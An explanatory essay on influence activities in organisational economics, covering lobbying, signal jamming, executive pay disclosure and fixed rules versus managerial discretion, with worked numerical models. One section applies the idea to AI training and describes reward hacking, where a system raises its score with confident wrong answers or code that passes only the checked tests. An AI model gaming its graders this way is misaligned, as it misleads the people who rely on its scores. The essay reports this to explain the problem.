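# Influence activities: how agents shape the evaluation of their own performance

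## What influence activities are and why evaluators cannot simply ignore them

An influence activity is anything a person does to sway a decision in their own favour, apart from doing the job better. Economists who study organisations use the term for behaviour such as lobbying for a larger budget, slanting a report or trying to win the boss's favour. The same theory covers chief executives, who can influence the directors who set their pay. It also applies to artificial intelligence (AI) systems, because developers train them to achieve high scores, and a system can sometimes raise its score without doing the task any better.

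A contested promotion is the simplest case. Ruth and Daniel settle claims at an insurance company, both want to become team leader, and one manager will choose between them at the end of the year. Each can improve their chances by settling claims quickly and accurately, which is what the company pays them to do. They can also take a management course on working days, volunteer for the one project the manager follows closely, leave an awkward backlog out of the monthly report, or praise the manager's ideas in meetings. Some of this may help the company a little, but it all takes time, and they would do much less of it if the manager had no decision to make.

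Influence activities involve three roles. The principal is whoever wants the work done well, here the company's owners. The agent, who may be a person or an AI system, does the work and receives the reward. The evaluator is the person, committee or program whose judgment sets that reward. In a corner shop, the owner is both principal and evaluator. In the insurance company, the manager judges on the owners' behalf, so Ruth and Daniel's prospects depend on what the manager happens to see, believe and like.

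The idea of influence activities is older than the term. As the economist Heikki Rantakari notes, Richard Cyert and James March wrote in 1963 that when parts of an organisation hold different information, they can be expected to manipulate it to manipulate the decision. The standard economic treatment is Paul Milgrom and John Roberts's *An Economic Approach to Influence Activities in Organizations* (1988). They explained influence as the rational, self-interested behaviour of people who know things the decision maker does not, and asked how an organisation should arrange itself in response.

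### What influence costs

In a later chapter, *Bargaining Costs, Influence Costs, and the Organization of Economic Activity* (1990, in a volume edited by James Alt and Kenneth Shepsle), Milgrom and Roberts divided the losses from influence into three categories, all of which they called influence costs.

The most visible loss is the time, effort and ingenuity that agents spend. Ruth spends hours on the management course that she could have spent on claims. Other employees waste time working out what is on the agenda and how it might affect them. Milgrom and Roberts also included managers who turn down a risky but profitable investment because a bad result would hurt their careers. These managers protect their records without lobbying anyone, and the company forgoes the profit.

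Influence also leads to worse decisions, even when the evaluator knows that the information is slanted. Milgrom and Roberts gave the example of the US Congress, which depends on the armed forces for information about military spending. Congress understands that the services may distort what they report, but it cannot separate the rivalry between services, the career ambitions of officers and the real concern for national security behind a request. Even if it could, it would still have to guess what the services know. An evaluator can correct for bias in a report only with a fair idea of its size and direction.

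Preventing influence activities also harms an organisation. It can restrict who talks to the decision maker, or promote by seniority so that there is nothing to lobby for, but it then misses information it needed, puts less qualified people in important posts, or loses good staff who can raise their pay only by leaving. Milgrom and Roberts counted these losses as influence costs, since no organisation would choose such policies if influence were not a problem. An organisation with no visible lobbying may therefore still be losing a lot through the policies that prevent it.

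### Productive and non-productive influence

*Subjective Performance Evaluation, Influence Activities, and Bureaucratic Work Behavior* (de Janvry, He and colleagues, 2023), a study of Chinese civil servants, uses a distinction between productive and non-productive influence from Milgrom and Roberts's 1988 essay. Productive influence is real work that the agent chooses with the evaluator in mind: extra effort on tasks the evaluator assigned, on parts of the job the evaluator can observe, or on projects the evaluator started. Non-productive influence consists of flattery and personal favours, which do nothing for the organisation's output.

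The word "productive" can mislead, because when Daniel volunteers for the manager's favourite project, the project benefits but the claims on his desk wait longer. Whether the company gains overall depends on how closely the manager's view of the job matches the company's interest in it. If the manager saw everything that mattered and weighed it correctly, working to impress the manager would be the same as working well. The harm comes from the gap between the manager's view and the company's interest, which tends to be wide in jobs with many loosely defined duties.

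Some activities don't fit neatly under either label. A management course may make Ruth a better team leader, and it gives the manager a reason to think so, but the company loses some of her work this year. Milgrom and Roberts treated polishing credentials in this way as a central example of influence.

### Why a policy of ignoring influence fails

Managers often cannot stop influence activities by adopting a policy of ignoring every attempt and, if that fails, punishing offenders severely, because they have no way to make the policy believable. Milgrom and Roberts (1990) considered this remedy and assumed that organisations use it wherever they can.

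In January the manager wants Ruth and Daniel to concentrate on claims, so he promises the team leader post to whichever of them settles claims best. The promise is good for the company because it gives both of them a reason to focus on that work. By December the work is over, and the manager's decision can no longer change how hard either of them tried. Suppose Ruth has settled 520 claims and Daniel 500, but Daniel has finished the management course and looks clearly better suited to running a team. The company would now do better with Daniel as team leader, so a manager who is free to decide and wants what is best for the company will break the promise and promote him.

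Ruth and Daniel can work all this out in January, so they give the promise little weight and sign up for the course. Economists call a policy like the manager's dynamically inconsistent, meaning that the best plan to announce beforehand is no longer the best one to follow when the time comes. The manager would gain from being unable to use the December information, but once it is available, using it is in the company's interest.

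Milgrom and Roberts thought that any contract containing this promise would leave gaps. Nobody can foresee every circumstance, ordinary language is ambiguous, and a court can enforce only terms that it can verify. A definition of "best at settling claims" would have to cover hard and easy claims, errors that surface two years later, and help given to colleagues. As long as the manager has the right to decide whatever the contract doesn't cover, the two candidates can still try to influence that decision. A fully binding promise would be a rigid rule that sometimes forced the company to pass over the better candidate.

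Influence activities are also hard to punish. De Janvry and colleagues pointed out that employees have reason to hide them, and that an observer who sees the behaviour cannot easily tell the motive. Daniel may have joined the project to be noticed, or because he is hardworking. He may praise the manager's idea because it is good. A manager who punished everything that looked like influence would also punish diligence and good manners.

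The manager could still avoid the lobbying by refusing to listen to either candidate, but would then lose the facts they could provide. The 1988 essay assumes that information valuable for the decision is directly available only to people with a personal stake in it. Ruth knows why her backlog grew, and Daniel knows which of his quick settlements were doubtful.

Influence can therefore carry information that a listener can use under the right conditions. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1985) studied decision makers who rely on verifiable facts supplied by people with a stake in the result. They found that a decision maker who knows which facts matter and understands what the other side wants may not need a rival source. If Daniel had a low error rate he would show it, so a sceptical manager reads his silence as a sign that the rate is high, and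 Daniel gains little by staying silent. Competition between the candidates does not generally reveal the truth to a naive or poorly informed manager, although sharply opposed interests can partly make up for what the manager lacks.

The theory therefore does not recommend eliminating influence activities. Milgrom (1986), in *Quasirents, Influence and Organization Form*, described the design of an organisation as a balance between influence costs and the better appraisal, coordination and planning that an executive can provide when free to decide case by case after seeing the information. Milgrom (1988), in *Employment Contracts, Influence Activities, and Efficient Organization Design*, argued for limiting this discretion mainly where a decision matters a great deal to employees and little to the organisation.

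### Honest evaluators face the problem too

The argument applies even when the manager is honest and competent. Milgrom and Roberts's 1990 chapter distinguished influence costs from the damage that people in authority do on their own initiative, by taking bribes, favouring a protégé or meddling because they feel managers ought to manage. Wiser and more honest people in charge would reduce that damage but would not remove influence costs, since the promise in the promotion case fails precisely because the manager wants what is best for the company.

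The chapter's main business example is Tenneco, then the largest conglomerate in the United States, which bought Houston Oil and Minerals in late 1980. Tenneco had decided to run Houston as an independent subsidiary. Houston usually paid its key people large bonuses linked to production, but a Tenneco executive spoke of the need to "ensure internal equity" in pay across the group. Within a year Tenneco had lost 34 per cent of Houston's management, 25 per cent of its exploration staff and 19 per cent of its production people, and could no longer maintain it as a distinct unit.

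Milgrom and Roberts suggested that Tenneco's executives may have disbelieved Houston's warnings about the effect of pay cuts, or that employees in other divisions may have envied Houston's pay and made an exception too hard to defend. Either way, they argued, the trouble arose because someone at Tenneco now had the authority to intervene. They offered these as likely explanations and did not document any lobbying, so the case illustrates the theory but does not test it.

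Economists already had a theory of rent-seeking, which concerns the resources that firms and citizens waste in competing for government favours such as tariffs and monopoly franchises. Milgrom and Roberts thought that any central authority, public or private, attracts this kind of waste, and that the more an authority can decide, the more people can gain by trying to influence it.

### How companies set executive pay

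Chief executives have unusually good access to their evaluators. In a US public company, the shareholders elect a board of directors, which appoints the chief executive. The board's compensation committee sets the top executives' pay or recommends it to the full board. The shareholders are the principal, the chief executive is the agent, and the committee is the evaluator.

Executive pay usually combines a salary, an annual bonus that depends on measures of performance, and equity awards. An equity award consists of shares or of options (rights to buy shares later at a fixed price). The company makes the award on the grant date. The executive comes to own the shares or options later, when they vest, often on condition that the executive still works there or that the company has met certain targets. Someone must choose the measures, the targets and the dates, and each choice can be worth a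 great deal to the executive.

Shareholders learn about these arrangements mainly from the proxy statement, which the company issues each year before its annual meeting. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, describes the requirements in its investor guide *Executive Compensation*. The company must report what it pays the chief executive, the chief financial officer and its three other highest-paid executive officers. A summary table gives the totals for three years, and a narrative section, the compensation discussion and analysis, explains the policies behind them. Shareholders hold a say-on-pay vote every one, two or three years. The law requires only an advisory vote, but the company must disclose whether and how it took the last result into account. The SEC enforces the disclosure rules but does not control how much executives are paid.

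These requirements may soon shrink. In November 2026 the SEC proposed focusing the disclosure on the chief executive and the chief financial officer. The existing rules remain in effect, and in *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster advised companies to follow them when preparing their 2027 statements.

The proxy statement also contains a short report from the committee. In one *Compensation Committee Report* from 2023, three directors stated that they had reviewed the compensation discussion and analysis, discussed it with management, and recommended that the board include it in the proxy statement. This is routine and is not evidence of misconduct. Management knows the business better than part-time directors can, but the document explains management's own pay. The committee is therefore in much the same position as the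 manager who has to ask Ruth about her own backlog.

### How developers train AI systems against scores

Scores shape an AI system's behaviour during training, even though it has no salary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two main stages. In pre-training, a model learns general patterns from billions or trillions of examples of text, images or other content. Post-training then refines it for particular uses. An important method at this stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs and receives positive feedback for desirable ones and negative feedback for undesirable ones. The training procedure adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections, to make it more likely to produce outputs like those that scored well.

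In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the feedback reflects which outputs people prefer. Because people cannot rate every output, developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those preferences. For mathematics and computer code, where answers can be right or wrong, developers use verifiable rewards, such as whether a program passes automatic tests. The grader is whatever produces the score. In this setting, the grader is the evaluator, the AI system is the agent, and the developer or user who wants the task done well is the principal.

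Like the insurance manager, the grader sees only part of what the principal cares about. If human raters prefer confident answers, training will favour confidence, even in wrong answers. If the tests for a program check only five cases, code that handles those five and fails on everything else gets full marks. Ruth and Daniel had to foresee that the course would benefit them, but an AI system in training need not foresee anything, because the procedure reinforces whatever raised the score, whether or not the developer intended it.

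## Models of effort spent on influence

Economists have built several simple mathematical models of how much effort agents put into influencing their evaluations. The models make different assumptions about what the agent stands to gain and what the evaluator knows. In some models influence only wastes time, while in others it also leads the evaluator to the wrong decision.

### Decisions that pay does not offset

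After people join a company, its managers make decisions that improve or worsen their jobs, such as where to post them or which office to close. In his 1988 paper on employment contracts, Milgrom argued that when changing jobs is costly, an efficient contract usually does not compensate employees for these decisions. If employees could move immediately to an equally good employer, their company would have to raise their pay whenever it made their jobs worse, and they would have little reason to care what it decided. Because moving is costly, they stay and bear the loss.

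The company could promise compensation in advance, but this is often poor value. Suppose it may post Ruth to a dull town, which would make her less happy without changing what an extra dollar is worth to her. Like most people, she prefers a steady income to a fluctuating one. The cheapest contract that will attract her then pays the same salary wherever she is posted, high enough to make up for the risk of the bad posting. She would still be less happy in the dull town, so she still cares where the company sends her.

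Ruth divides a fixed amount of working time between production and influence. She will lobby until one more hour of it adds only as much to her expected benefit as an hour of production would. Suppose s hours of lobbying give her a chance p(s) of getting her way, the decision is worth k to her, and she personally gains w from an hour of production. She then chooses s so that p′(s) × k = w, where p′(s) is the increase in her chance from one more hour of lobbying.

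Suppose Ruth and Daniel both want the one vacancy in a pleasant office, which is worth $4,000 to either of them. Lobbying for s hours raises a candidate's chance of getting it by √s/40 and lowers the rival's by the same amount. An hour spent on claims earns each of them $10 in bonuses. Both will then lobby for 25 hours, at which point another hour adds a quarter of a percentage point to the chance of winning, worth the same $10. Their efforts cancel out, so each still has an even chance, and the company has lost 50 hours of work. If the office were worth $8,000, each would lobby for 100 hours.

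This waste depends on two assumptions, that the decision affects the employees' welfare without any offsetting change in pay and that someone has discretion over it. If the company paid $4,000 extra in the less pleasant office, or if nobody could choose who went where, the lobbying would stop. Milgrom's argument for limiting discretion is strongest in a case like this, where the company doesn't care which employee gets the vacancy.

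### Credentials and promotion

In the promotion model that Milgrom and Roberts published the same year, influence can also give the company useful information. Candidates divide their time between their current jobs and building credentials for the next one. The company wants to promote the candidate best suited to the higher post, and credentials are evidence of suitability.

Whether the company gains or loses depends on what the credentials reveal. Suppose the management course takes ten days, and Ruth and Daniel each settle two claims a day. If both attend, the company loses 40 settled claims. If they then do equally well on the course, the manager learns nothing about which to choose. If the course shows that Daniel is far better at handling people, the information may well be worth 40 claims. Neither candidate has any reason to weigh the information against the lost claims, because each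 cares about their own chances. Both may therefore take the course even when the company would prefer that they didn't.

This result depends on the two jobs requiring different abilities. If settling claims were the best available evidence that someone could lead a team, the same ambition would make Ruth and Daniel settle more claims. The company can achieve part of this effect by giving current work more weight in promotions. Milgrom and Roberts concluded in their 1988 essay that an efficient organisation changes its criteria, and who takes part in its decisions, before it uses financial incentives to redirect effort.

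### Signal jamming

Agents may have to put effort into improving a signal of their performance even when the evaluator expects that effort and discounts the signal for it. Economists call this signal jamming. The standard model comes from *Managerial Incentive Problems* (Holmstrom, 1999), a paper that dates from 1982.

In a simple version, neither the agent nor the evaluator knows the agent's ability. Both believe that it is drawn from a normal distribution with an average of 10 and a variance of 1. The evaluator sees a signal

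z = ability + m + noise,

where m is the amount of influence and the noise is normally distributed with an average of zero and a variance of 1. Influence costs the agent m²/2, so each additional unit costs more than the last. The evaluator cannot see m. After observing z, the evaluator pays the agent's expected ability, as an employer would have to do if rivals had seen the same signal.

The evaluator knows the agent's costs and rewards and can therefore work out how much influence to expect. Call this amount m*. After subtracting it from z, the evaluator is left with ability plus noise. These vary equally, so the best estimate attributes half of any surprise to ability:

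pay = 10 + ½ × (z − m* − 10).

In general, the weight on the signal is the variance of ability divided by the sum of the two variances. Here it is ½, so one more unit of influence raises pay by ½. The marginal cost of influence is m, so the agent chooses m = ½. The evaluator can do the same calculation and expects this choice.

If the signal is 12, the evaluator subtracts the expected ½, sees that the remaining 11.5 is 1.5 above average, attributes half of this to ability and pays 10.75. Without influence, the signal would have been 11.5 and the pay would have been the same. The evaluator isn't fooled and average pay is still 10, but each agent has spent (½)²/2, or 1/8, on influence.

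An agent who refused to take part would do worse, because the evaluator would still subtract ½. The agent's expected pay would fall by ¼, and the effort saved would be worth only 1/8. An evaluator who expected honesty (m* = 0) would be wrong, because the agent would then put in the same 1/8 of effort to gain ¼ in pay. Holmstrom compared the agent's position to a rat race, in which anyone who does less than expected looks less able than they are.

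A more accurate signal increases the waste. If the variance of the noise falls from 1 to ¼, the weight on the signal rises to 1/(1 + ¼) = 0.8. Influence also rises to 0.8, and its cost rises to 0.32, more than two and a half times the earlier cost.

| Variance of the noise | Weight on the signal | Influence (m) | Wasted effort (m²/2) | Remaining variance of ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.8 |
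| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| ¼ | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.2 |

The last column gives the evaluator's uncertainty about ability after seeing the signal. The evaluator learns more from the accurate signal and gives it more weight, so the agent has more reason to influence it. Making a signal harder to influence also improves it, but reduces waste. If the cost of influence doubles to m² while the weight stays at 0.8, the agent chooses m = 0.4 and wastes 0.16 instead of 0.32, and the evaluator loses no information.

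Influence also declines as the evaluator gets to know the agent. If both variances are 1, the evaluator gives the first signal a weight of a half, the second a third and the third a quarter. Holmstrom found that effort falls towards zero as the evaluator learns a fixed ability, but continues indefinitely if ability keeps changing. Newcomers normally face the most pressure to exert influence, because the evaluator knows least about them.

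In Holmstrom's own model, the hidden effort is ordinary work, which raises output. The economist Eugene Fama had suggested that concern for their reputations would make managers work as hard as they should, even without performance pay. Holmstrom showed that this holds only under narrow conditions, but the same mechanism can still do some good. In the example above, all the effort is wasted because m is assumed to add nothing to output. Holmstrom compared this case to students working hard for better grades in a school that teaches nothing of productive value.

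The reasoning also covers decisions other than pay. Gibbons (2009), in *Inside Organizations*, used it to restate Milgrom and Roberts's theory. Suppose headquarters wants to match a division's budget to its prospects, while the division head always wants a budget larger by an amount d. Each side's loss is the square of the gap between the actual budget and the one it wants. In equilibrium, the marginal cost of lobbying equals 2d times the weight on the signal. With the variances and costs of the first example, lobbying equals d. A division head who wants 3 units more than headquarters does will therefore choose a lobbying level of 3, at a cost of 4.5, and get no more on average than if lobbying were impossible.

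*An Influence-Cost Model of Organizational Practices and Firm Boundaries* (Powell, 2013) extends this to two managers and two decisions. Each manager's influence equals the number of decisions the other controls, multiplied by how much the manager cares about them, how far the two disagree and the weight on the signal. Only the other manager's decisions count because managers have nobody to persuade about their own. Powell gives the example of IBM, where the head of the personal computer division in Boca Raton, Florida, regularly spent several days a week in Armonk, New York, dealing with internal politics and getting approval for his actions after the company took authority away from the division in 1984.

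### When the evaluator is misled

The evaluator in the signal-jamming model can subtract the right amount because every agent has the same known reasons to influence the signal. Real evaluators rarely know this much. Daniel may enjoy praising the manager's ideas, while Ruth finds it embarrassing. A manager who cannot tell which of them enjoys it and discounts both by the same amount will overrate Daniel and underrate Ruth.

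Paul Fischer and Robert Verrecchia analysed this problem in 2000, using the example of a manager who reports a company's earnings to investors. Nguyen (2015) works through their equations in *Reporting Bias*. The manager can add a bias to the report, but incurs a penalty that rises with the square of the bias. Investors do not know x, the amount the manager gains from a higher share price. The manager wants a high price if x is positive and a low price if it is negative.

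In a simplified example, the company's true value has an average of zero and a variance of 1, and the manager knows it exactly. Bias b costs the manager b²/2. Investors subtract the average bias from the report and multiply the rest by a weight that reflects how far they trust it. Since a unit of bias raises the price by this weight, the manager chooses a bias equal to the weight times x. The weight in turn depends on how much the bias varies:

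weight = variance of value / (variance of value + variance of bias).

Suppose x has an average of 2 and a variance of 4 across managers. Both conditions then hold when the weight is ½. Each manager adds a bias of x/2, which has an average of 1 and a variance of 1, so true value and manipulation each account for half the variance of the corrected report. A manager with x = 4 adds 2, investors subtract 1, and the price is ½ higher than the average manager would have obtained for the same company. A manager with x = 0 reports honestly and gets a price ½ lower than the average manager would. Investors price companies correctly on average but misprice individual ones, and half of their original uncertainty remains.

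If every manager had x = 2 and investors knew it, they would subtract the bias exactly, and the price would equal the true value. But because investors would then trust the corrected report completely, each unit of bias would raise the price by a full unit, and managers would add 2 units of bias instead of an average of 1. The average cost of manipulation would rise from 1 to 2. When investors know more about managers' motives, prices are more accurate, but managers also distort their reports more.

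*How Much Does The Market Know* (2019) distinguishes between what investors know about the company and what they know about the manager's incentives. When investors know more about the company from other sources, they rely less on the manager's report, and the manager gains less by distorting it. When investors know more about the manager's incentives, the price reacts more strongly to the report and the bias grows.

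Managers can also profit from manipulation in this model, whereas in the signal-jamming example every agent would be better off if influence were impossible. Fischer and Verrecchia's managers gain on average when the variance of x exceeds the square of its average, that is, when investors are unsure whether a manager wants to push the price up or down. In the example both quantities are 4, so the managers break even. If investors know that most managers want a high price, they discount all reports heavily, and managers bear the cost of biasing their reports for little gain.

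Investors misjudge individual companies because they are uncertain about each manager's motives, x. If they knew x, these errors would disappear, even though they still could not see the bias itself. Uncertainty about motives is also part of the difficulty Congress has with military spending requests.

### Rewards that draw effort away from unmeasured work

An employer might try to counter influence by paying more for measured results. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explained why this can backfire when a job has several parts. In their model, the agent divides attention among tasks, and how burdensome the work is depends on the total attention given. The employer has imperfect measures of some tasks and perhaps none of others, and pays a fixed sum plus a bonus for each measure. Raising the bonus for one task leads the agent to give less attention to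 the others.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's leading example is a plan to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Suppose a teacher is willing to work 40 hours a week for a fixed salary and does not mind how the hours are divided. The school can ask for 20 hours on basic skills and 20 on curiosity, creative thinking and clear expression, and the teacher will comply. If the school then adds even a small bonus for test scores, the teacher will spend all 40 hours on basic skills. Most teachers care about more than the bonus, so the real shift would be smaller, but in the same direction. They also mentioned a geography teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 gave pupils the answers to a state test to improve her own performance rating.

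Their general result is that the case for rewarding one activity weakens as competing activities become harder to measure. A fixed wage can be the best contract even when the employer has a good measure of part of the work and the agent would respond strongly to a bonus. They suggested that this may be why a magazine pays a freelance writer by the word but gives a staff reporter a salary. Their argument assumes that people on a fixed wage still do a reasonable amount of work.

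Influence can be one of the agent's tasks. In a simple model by Gibbons, the principal values only real work, but the performance measure also rises with a second kind of effort. Each kind of effort costs the agent half its square. With a bonus of 1 per unit of measured performance, the agent supplies one unit of each. The real work is worth 1 and the two efforts together cost 1, so there is no net gain. The best bonus is ½, which produces half a unit of each. The work is then worth ½ and the efforts cost ¼, for a net gain of ¼. If the measure responded only to real work, the principal could pay a bonus of 1 and gain ½.

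The employer therefore has reason to weaken the reward, which leads the agent to put less effort into real work as well as influence. This happens because the measure cannot separate the two, even though influence takes no time from real work in Gibbons's example. The loss would be greater if they also competed for the agent's attention, as in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model.

### Why failing divisions lobby hardest

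The incentive to lobby also depends on a group's prospects. Meyer, Milgrom and Roberts (1992), in *Organizational Prospects, Influence Costs, and Ownership Changes*, found that the prospect of decline and layoffs creates additional influence costs in companies with several divisions. Employees of a shrinking division may lose jobs they could not easily replace, so they have a strong reason to argue that its troubles are temporary. Growth gives employees less reason to lobby, partly because many of the new jobs go to people who have not yet joined the company and cannot lobby for them.

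The lobbying can be wasteful even if it fails. Scharfstein and Stein (2000) pointed out in *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets* that in Meyer, Milgrom and Roberts's model, headquarters invests the right amount in each division. The only loss is the time and effort that managers spend trying in vain to save their divisions from cuts. As in signal jamming, headquarters expects the lobbying and allows for it, but managers still lobby because staying silent would make their divisions look even worse.

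Meyer and colleagues found that these additional costs would be smaller or absent in a company that concentrates on one business. They used this to help explain why companies often sell their worst-performing divisions, and why the buyers tend to be firms already in a related business. A division on its own can't ask for money from a profitable sister division. Milgrom and Roberts made the same point about universities that require each school to cover its own costs. Professors still complain that colleagues in other schools earn more, but they have less to gain from it because the university cannot easily move money between schools.

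Scharfstein and Stein proposed a different reason for weak divisions to lobby more. In their model, a manager divides a fixed amount of time between running the division and seeking a better deal from the chief executive. The manager may cultivate outside job offers, such as by speaking at unnecessary conferences, or keep the division's accounts so obscure that a successor would struggle to take over. Managers also benefit from their division's output through perks and prestige. Suppose an hour of good management is worth $50 to the head of a strong division and $10 to the head of a weak one, while an hour spent on raising an outside offer is worth $30 to either. Only the head of the weak division will spend time on the offer. The strong division's manager may also gain so much from staying that a better outside offer would bring no extra pay.

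Employees in Meyer, Milgrom and Roberts's model lobby because they have more to lose, while managers in Scharfstein and Stein's do so because they give up less useful work. Lobbying by division managers does not by itself misdirect investment, since the chief executive could satisfy them with cash. Scharfstein and Stein's model produces misdirected investment because the chief executive is an agent too. The chief executive personally loses more by paying a manager in cash than by giving the weak division too large a share of the investment budget, even though the company's investors would prefer the cash payment.

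## Fixed rules against managerial discretion

An organisation can prevent lobbying by fixing a decision in advance. The insurance company could give places in its pleasant office to its longest-serving employees, and Ruth and Daniel would have nobody to persuade. But the company would lose whenever the longest-serving candidate was the wrong person for the place. Milgrom therefore wanted to limit discretion mainly where employees care far more about the decision than the organisation does.

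### When a rule costs less than lobbying

Suppose n employees each neglect work worth c to the company to lobby a manager about a decision. The manager's decision would be worth g more to the company than following a fixed rule. If the rule stops all lobbying, the company saves nc and loses g, so the rule is better when nc is greater than g.

In the earlier example, Ruth and Daniel each spent 25 hours lobbying for the vacancy in the pleasant office. If an hour of claims work is worth $40 to the company, the lobbying costs $1,000 per person (c) and $2,000 in total (nc). Letting a manager choose might gain the company perhaps $300 over drawing lots, so it should draw lots. Lobbying for the team leader post might also cost $2,000, but if choosing the better leader is worth $15,000, the manager should decide.

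The employees' stakes change only the cost of lobbying. When the vacancy was worth twice as much to the two candidates, each lobbied for 100 hours, which would cost the company $8,000, but the value of the manager's judgment would still be $300. A decision's importance does not by itself justify discretion, because g is small whenever following a simple rule would give almost as good a result as the manager's choice. g includes the value of any useful facts that the candidates supply while lobbying.

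Milgrom and Roberts's chapter in the Alt and Shepsle volume discusses how De Beers, which supplied 80 to 85 per cent of the world diamond market in 1980, sold its stones. Each customer told De Beers what it wanted, and De Beers offered it a box of sorted stones at a fixed price. De Beers stopped inviting customers who refused the box. In an ordinary market, buyers would have examined every stone closely in order to haggle, although it mattered little overall which of them got which stones. Milgrom and Roberts classed avoiding this as a saving in bargaining costs, but it involves the same comparison between the effort people spend trying to influence an outcome and how much the outcome matters overall.

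### Ways to limit influence and what they cost

Promotion by seniority gives candidates no reason to try to win the boss's favor, because they cannot change when they joined. But the company sometimes promotes the wrong person, and it loses the extra effort that people make to win a promotion on merit. Many firms accept at least some of these drawbacks. Prendergast and Topel (1996), in *Favoritism in Organizations*, cite a finding that only 14 per cent of nonunion firms decide layoffs on productivity alone, without regard to seniority.

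Firms may favour senior staff for reasons other than preventing lobbying. Ke, Li and Powell point out that opportunities for promotion arise unevenly over the years, and that the prospect of being promoted once senior motivates a worker in every earlier period at the firm. The popularity of seniority rules is therefore weak evidence that companies fear lobbying.

Narrow pay differences make employees care less about who wins. In the office example, halving the value of the prize cuts the lobbying by three quarters. But a small pay rise also gives employees little reason to work hard for a promotion, and the best employees may leave for companies that pay more. Milgrom and Roberts described how Japanese firms combined small pay differences among people of the same age with lifetime employment for key decision makers and promotion largely by seniority. They argued that these firms could involve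 employees widely in decisions because the employees had little to gain from slanting their advice.

Managers can also make it harder for people to lobby them. Powell mentions executives who overfill their diaries, work far away from those who want their attention, or decide before useful information arrives. A company can also assign decisions to people who follow rules strictly and are known to be impossible to persuade. These arrangements are more believable than a promise to ignore lobbying, which a manager would be tempted to break. But they also keep out accurate warnings and employees' ideas for improving the work.

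Fixed budgets give division heads little reason to lobby for one another's money, as in universities that make each school cover its own costs. But they also prevent headquarters from moving money to the division with the best use for it. Milgrom and Roberts explained legal limits on damages in a similar way. A limit leaves litigants less to fight over, though it may leave some injured people without full compensation.

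Splitting up a company removes the shared authority that people would lobby. Powell cites Silke Forbes and Mara Lederman, who studied major US airlines and the regional carriers that fly for them. They argued in 2009 that the main obstacle to a merger is that lower-paid regional staff would lobby for the major airline's pay. Staying separate avoids this lobbying, but the major airline then cannot order its partner to change a schedule.

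### Powell's model of rigid practices

Powell's model of two managers and two decisions helps explain when a company should accept such losses. The managers try to influence each other by biasing a signal about the state of the market.

The managers first choose who will make the two decisions and whether to have an open or closed door. One manager can make both decisions, as in a single firm, or each manager can make one, as in two independent firms. If the door is closed, nobody sees the signal, so there is nothing to influence, and the decisions are based on the managers' initial beliefs.

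Suppose Anna has a stake of 1.2 in each decision and Ben has a stake of 1. The market and the noise in the signal both have a variance of 1, so the signal gets a weight of ½. If Anna controls both decisions and they disagree by 2, Ben loses 4 because he dislikes her choices, and his influence adds another 2 to the total loss. Shutting out his influence removes the 2 but makes the decisions less accurate, which adds 1.1. The total loss falls from 6 to 5.1.

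| Arrangement | Loss when they disagree by 1 | Loss when they disagree by 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Anna controls both decisions, open door | 1.50 | 6.00 |
| One decision each, open door | 1.41 | 5.62 |
| Anna controls both decisions, closed door | 2.10 | 5.10 |
| One decision each, closed door | 2.20 | 5.50 |

All four arrangements also share a loss of 1.1, which the table leaves out, because even an open door gives only an imperfect signal.

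Anna and Ben do best as independent firms with an open door when they disagree a little, and as one firm with a closed door when they disagree a lot. Independence reduces the value of the work lost to influence because each manager contests only one decision and gives up only the least valuable hours. When Ben has to contest both decisions, he gives up more important work.

If the two firms merged and kept an open-door policy, the loss in the right-hand column would rise from 5.62 to 6. Powell therefore expects stricter rules within firms than between them. On this view, the bureaucracy people complain about in large companies is a way of making central control workable.

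Powell also suggests, as a supposition, that more complex decisions may attract more influence. The closest result in the model is that uncertainty makes managers rely more on the signal, which increases influence. This alone does not justify closing the door, because the information is also worth more. If the variance of the market rises from 1 to 4 while Anna controls both decisions and they disagree by 2, the loss from influence rises from 2 to 5.12. The loss from closing the door rises from 1.1 to 7.04, so the door should now stay open. In this model, a closed door works best when the manager already knows a lot.

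Powell used the model to reinterpret a survey by Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen, who scored manufacturers on 18 management practices and found that firms with higher scores had higher sales and profits and were less likely to go out of business. In Powell's account, some low-scoring firms have closed-door policies because their managers disagree sharply, and the disagreement would hurt their results under any policy. Forcing such a firm to drop its closed-door policy would make it do worse. This assumes that firms choose their practices well. Powell accepts that outside help could benefit managers who are mistaken or do not know of better methods, and the survey's correlation fits that explanation too.

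### The case for discretion

In Powell's model, influence never brings the decision maker useful information. Antonelli (2014), in *Organizational Governance*, assumed that it does and reached a conclusion much more favourable to discretion. In her model, the organisation gains a fixed sum from a correct decision and loses the same sum from a wrong one. If $10,000 is at stake and a rule is right 60 per cent of the time, the rule is worth $2,000 on average. If the evidence that candidates bring to a manager raises the chance of a correct decision to 80 per cent, the average rises to $6,000. If gathering and checking that evidence costs $1,500, discretion leaves the organisation $2,500 better off than the rule.

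Antonelli concluded that discretion always produces a net gain if the manager pursues the organisation's goals and can verify what people claim. A manager who hears nothing can still do what the rule would have required, and the organisation can use pay to limit the time that employees spend on influence. But discretion produces a net gain only if the first hours of lobbying benefit the organisation more than they harm it. They bring almost no benefit when it hardly matters to the organisation who gets the pleasant office, so there is still a case for a rule in that situation.

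Antonelli also pointed to Italy, where perceived corruption grew despite reforms that narrowed officials' discretion. On a scale where 10 means very honest, the country's score fell from 5.5 in 2001 to 3.9 in 2011. She recommended strengthening organisations' ethical culture. The figures are only suggestive, because perceptions might have worsened even more without the reforms.

Employees can also game a fixed measure that determines their pay. *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1993) describes how Dun & Bradstreet paid the salespeople for its credit reports a commission only if a customer bought a larger subscription than the year before. In 1989 the company faced lawsuits alleging that salespeople had overstated customers' past use to sell more. Sears paid its car repair mechanics according to the profits from repairs that customers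 authorised, and mechanics misled customers into paying for unnecessary work. Sears abolished the scheme in 1992. Because a formula set their pay, these employees could increase it by inflating the measured results, without having to win over a boss.

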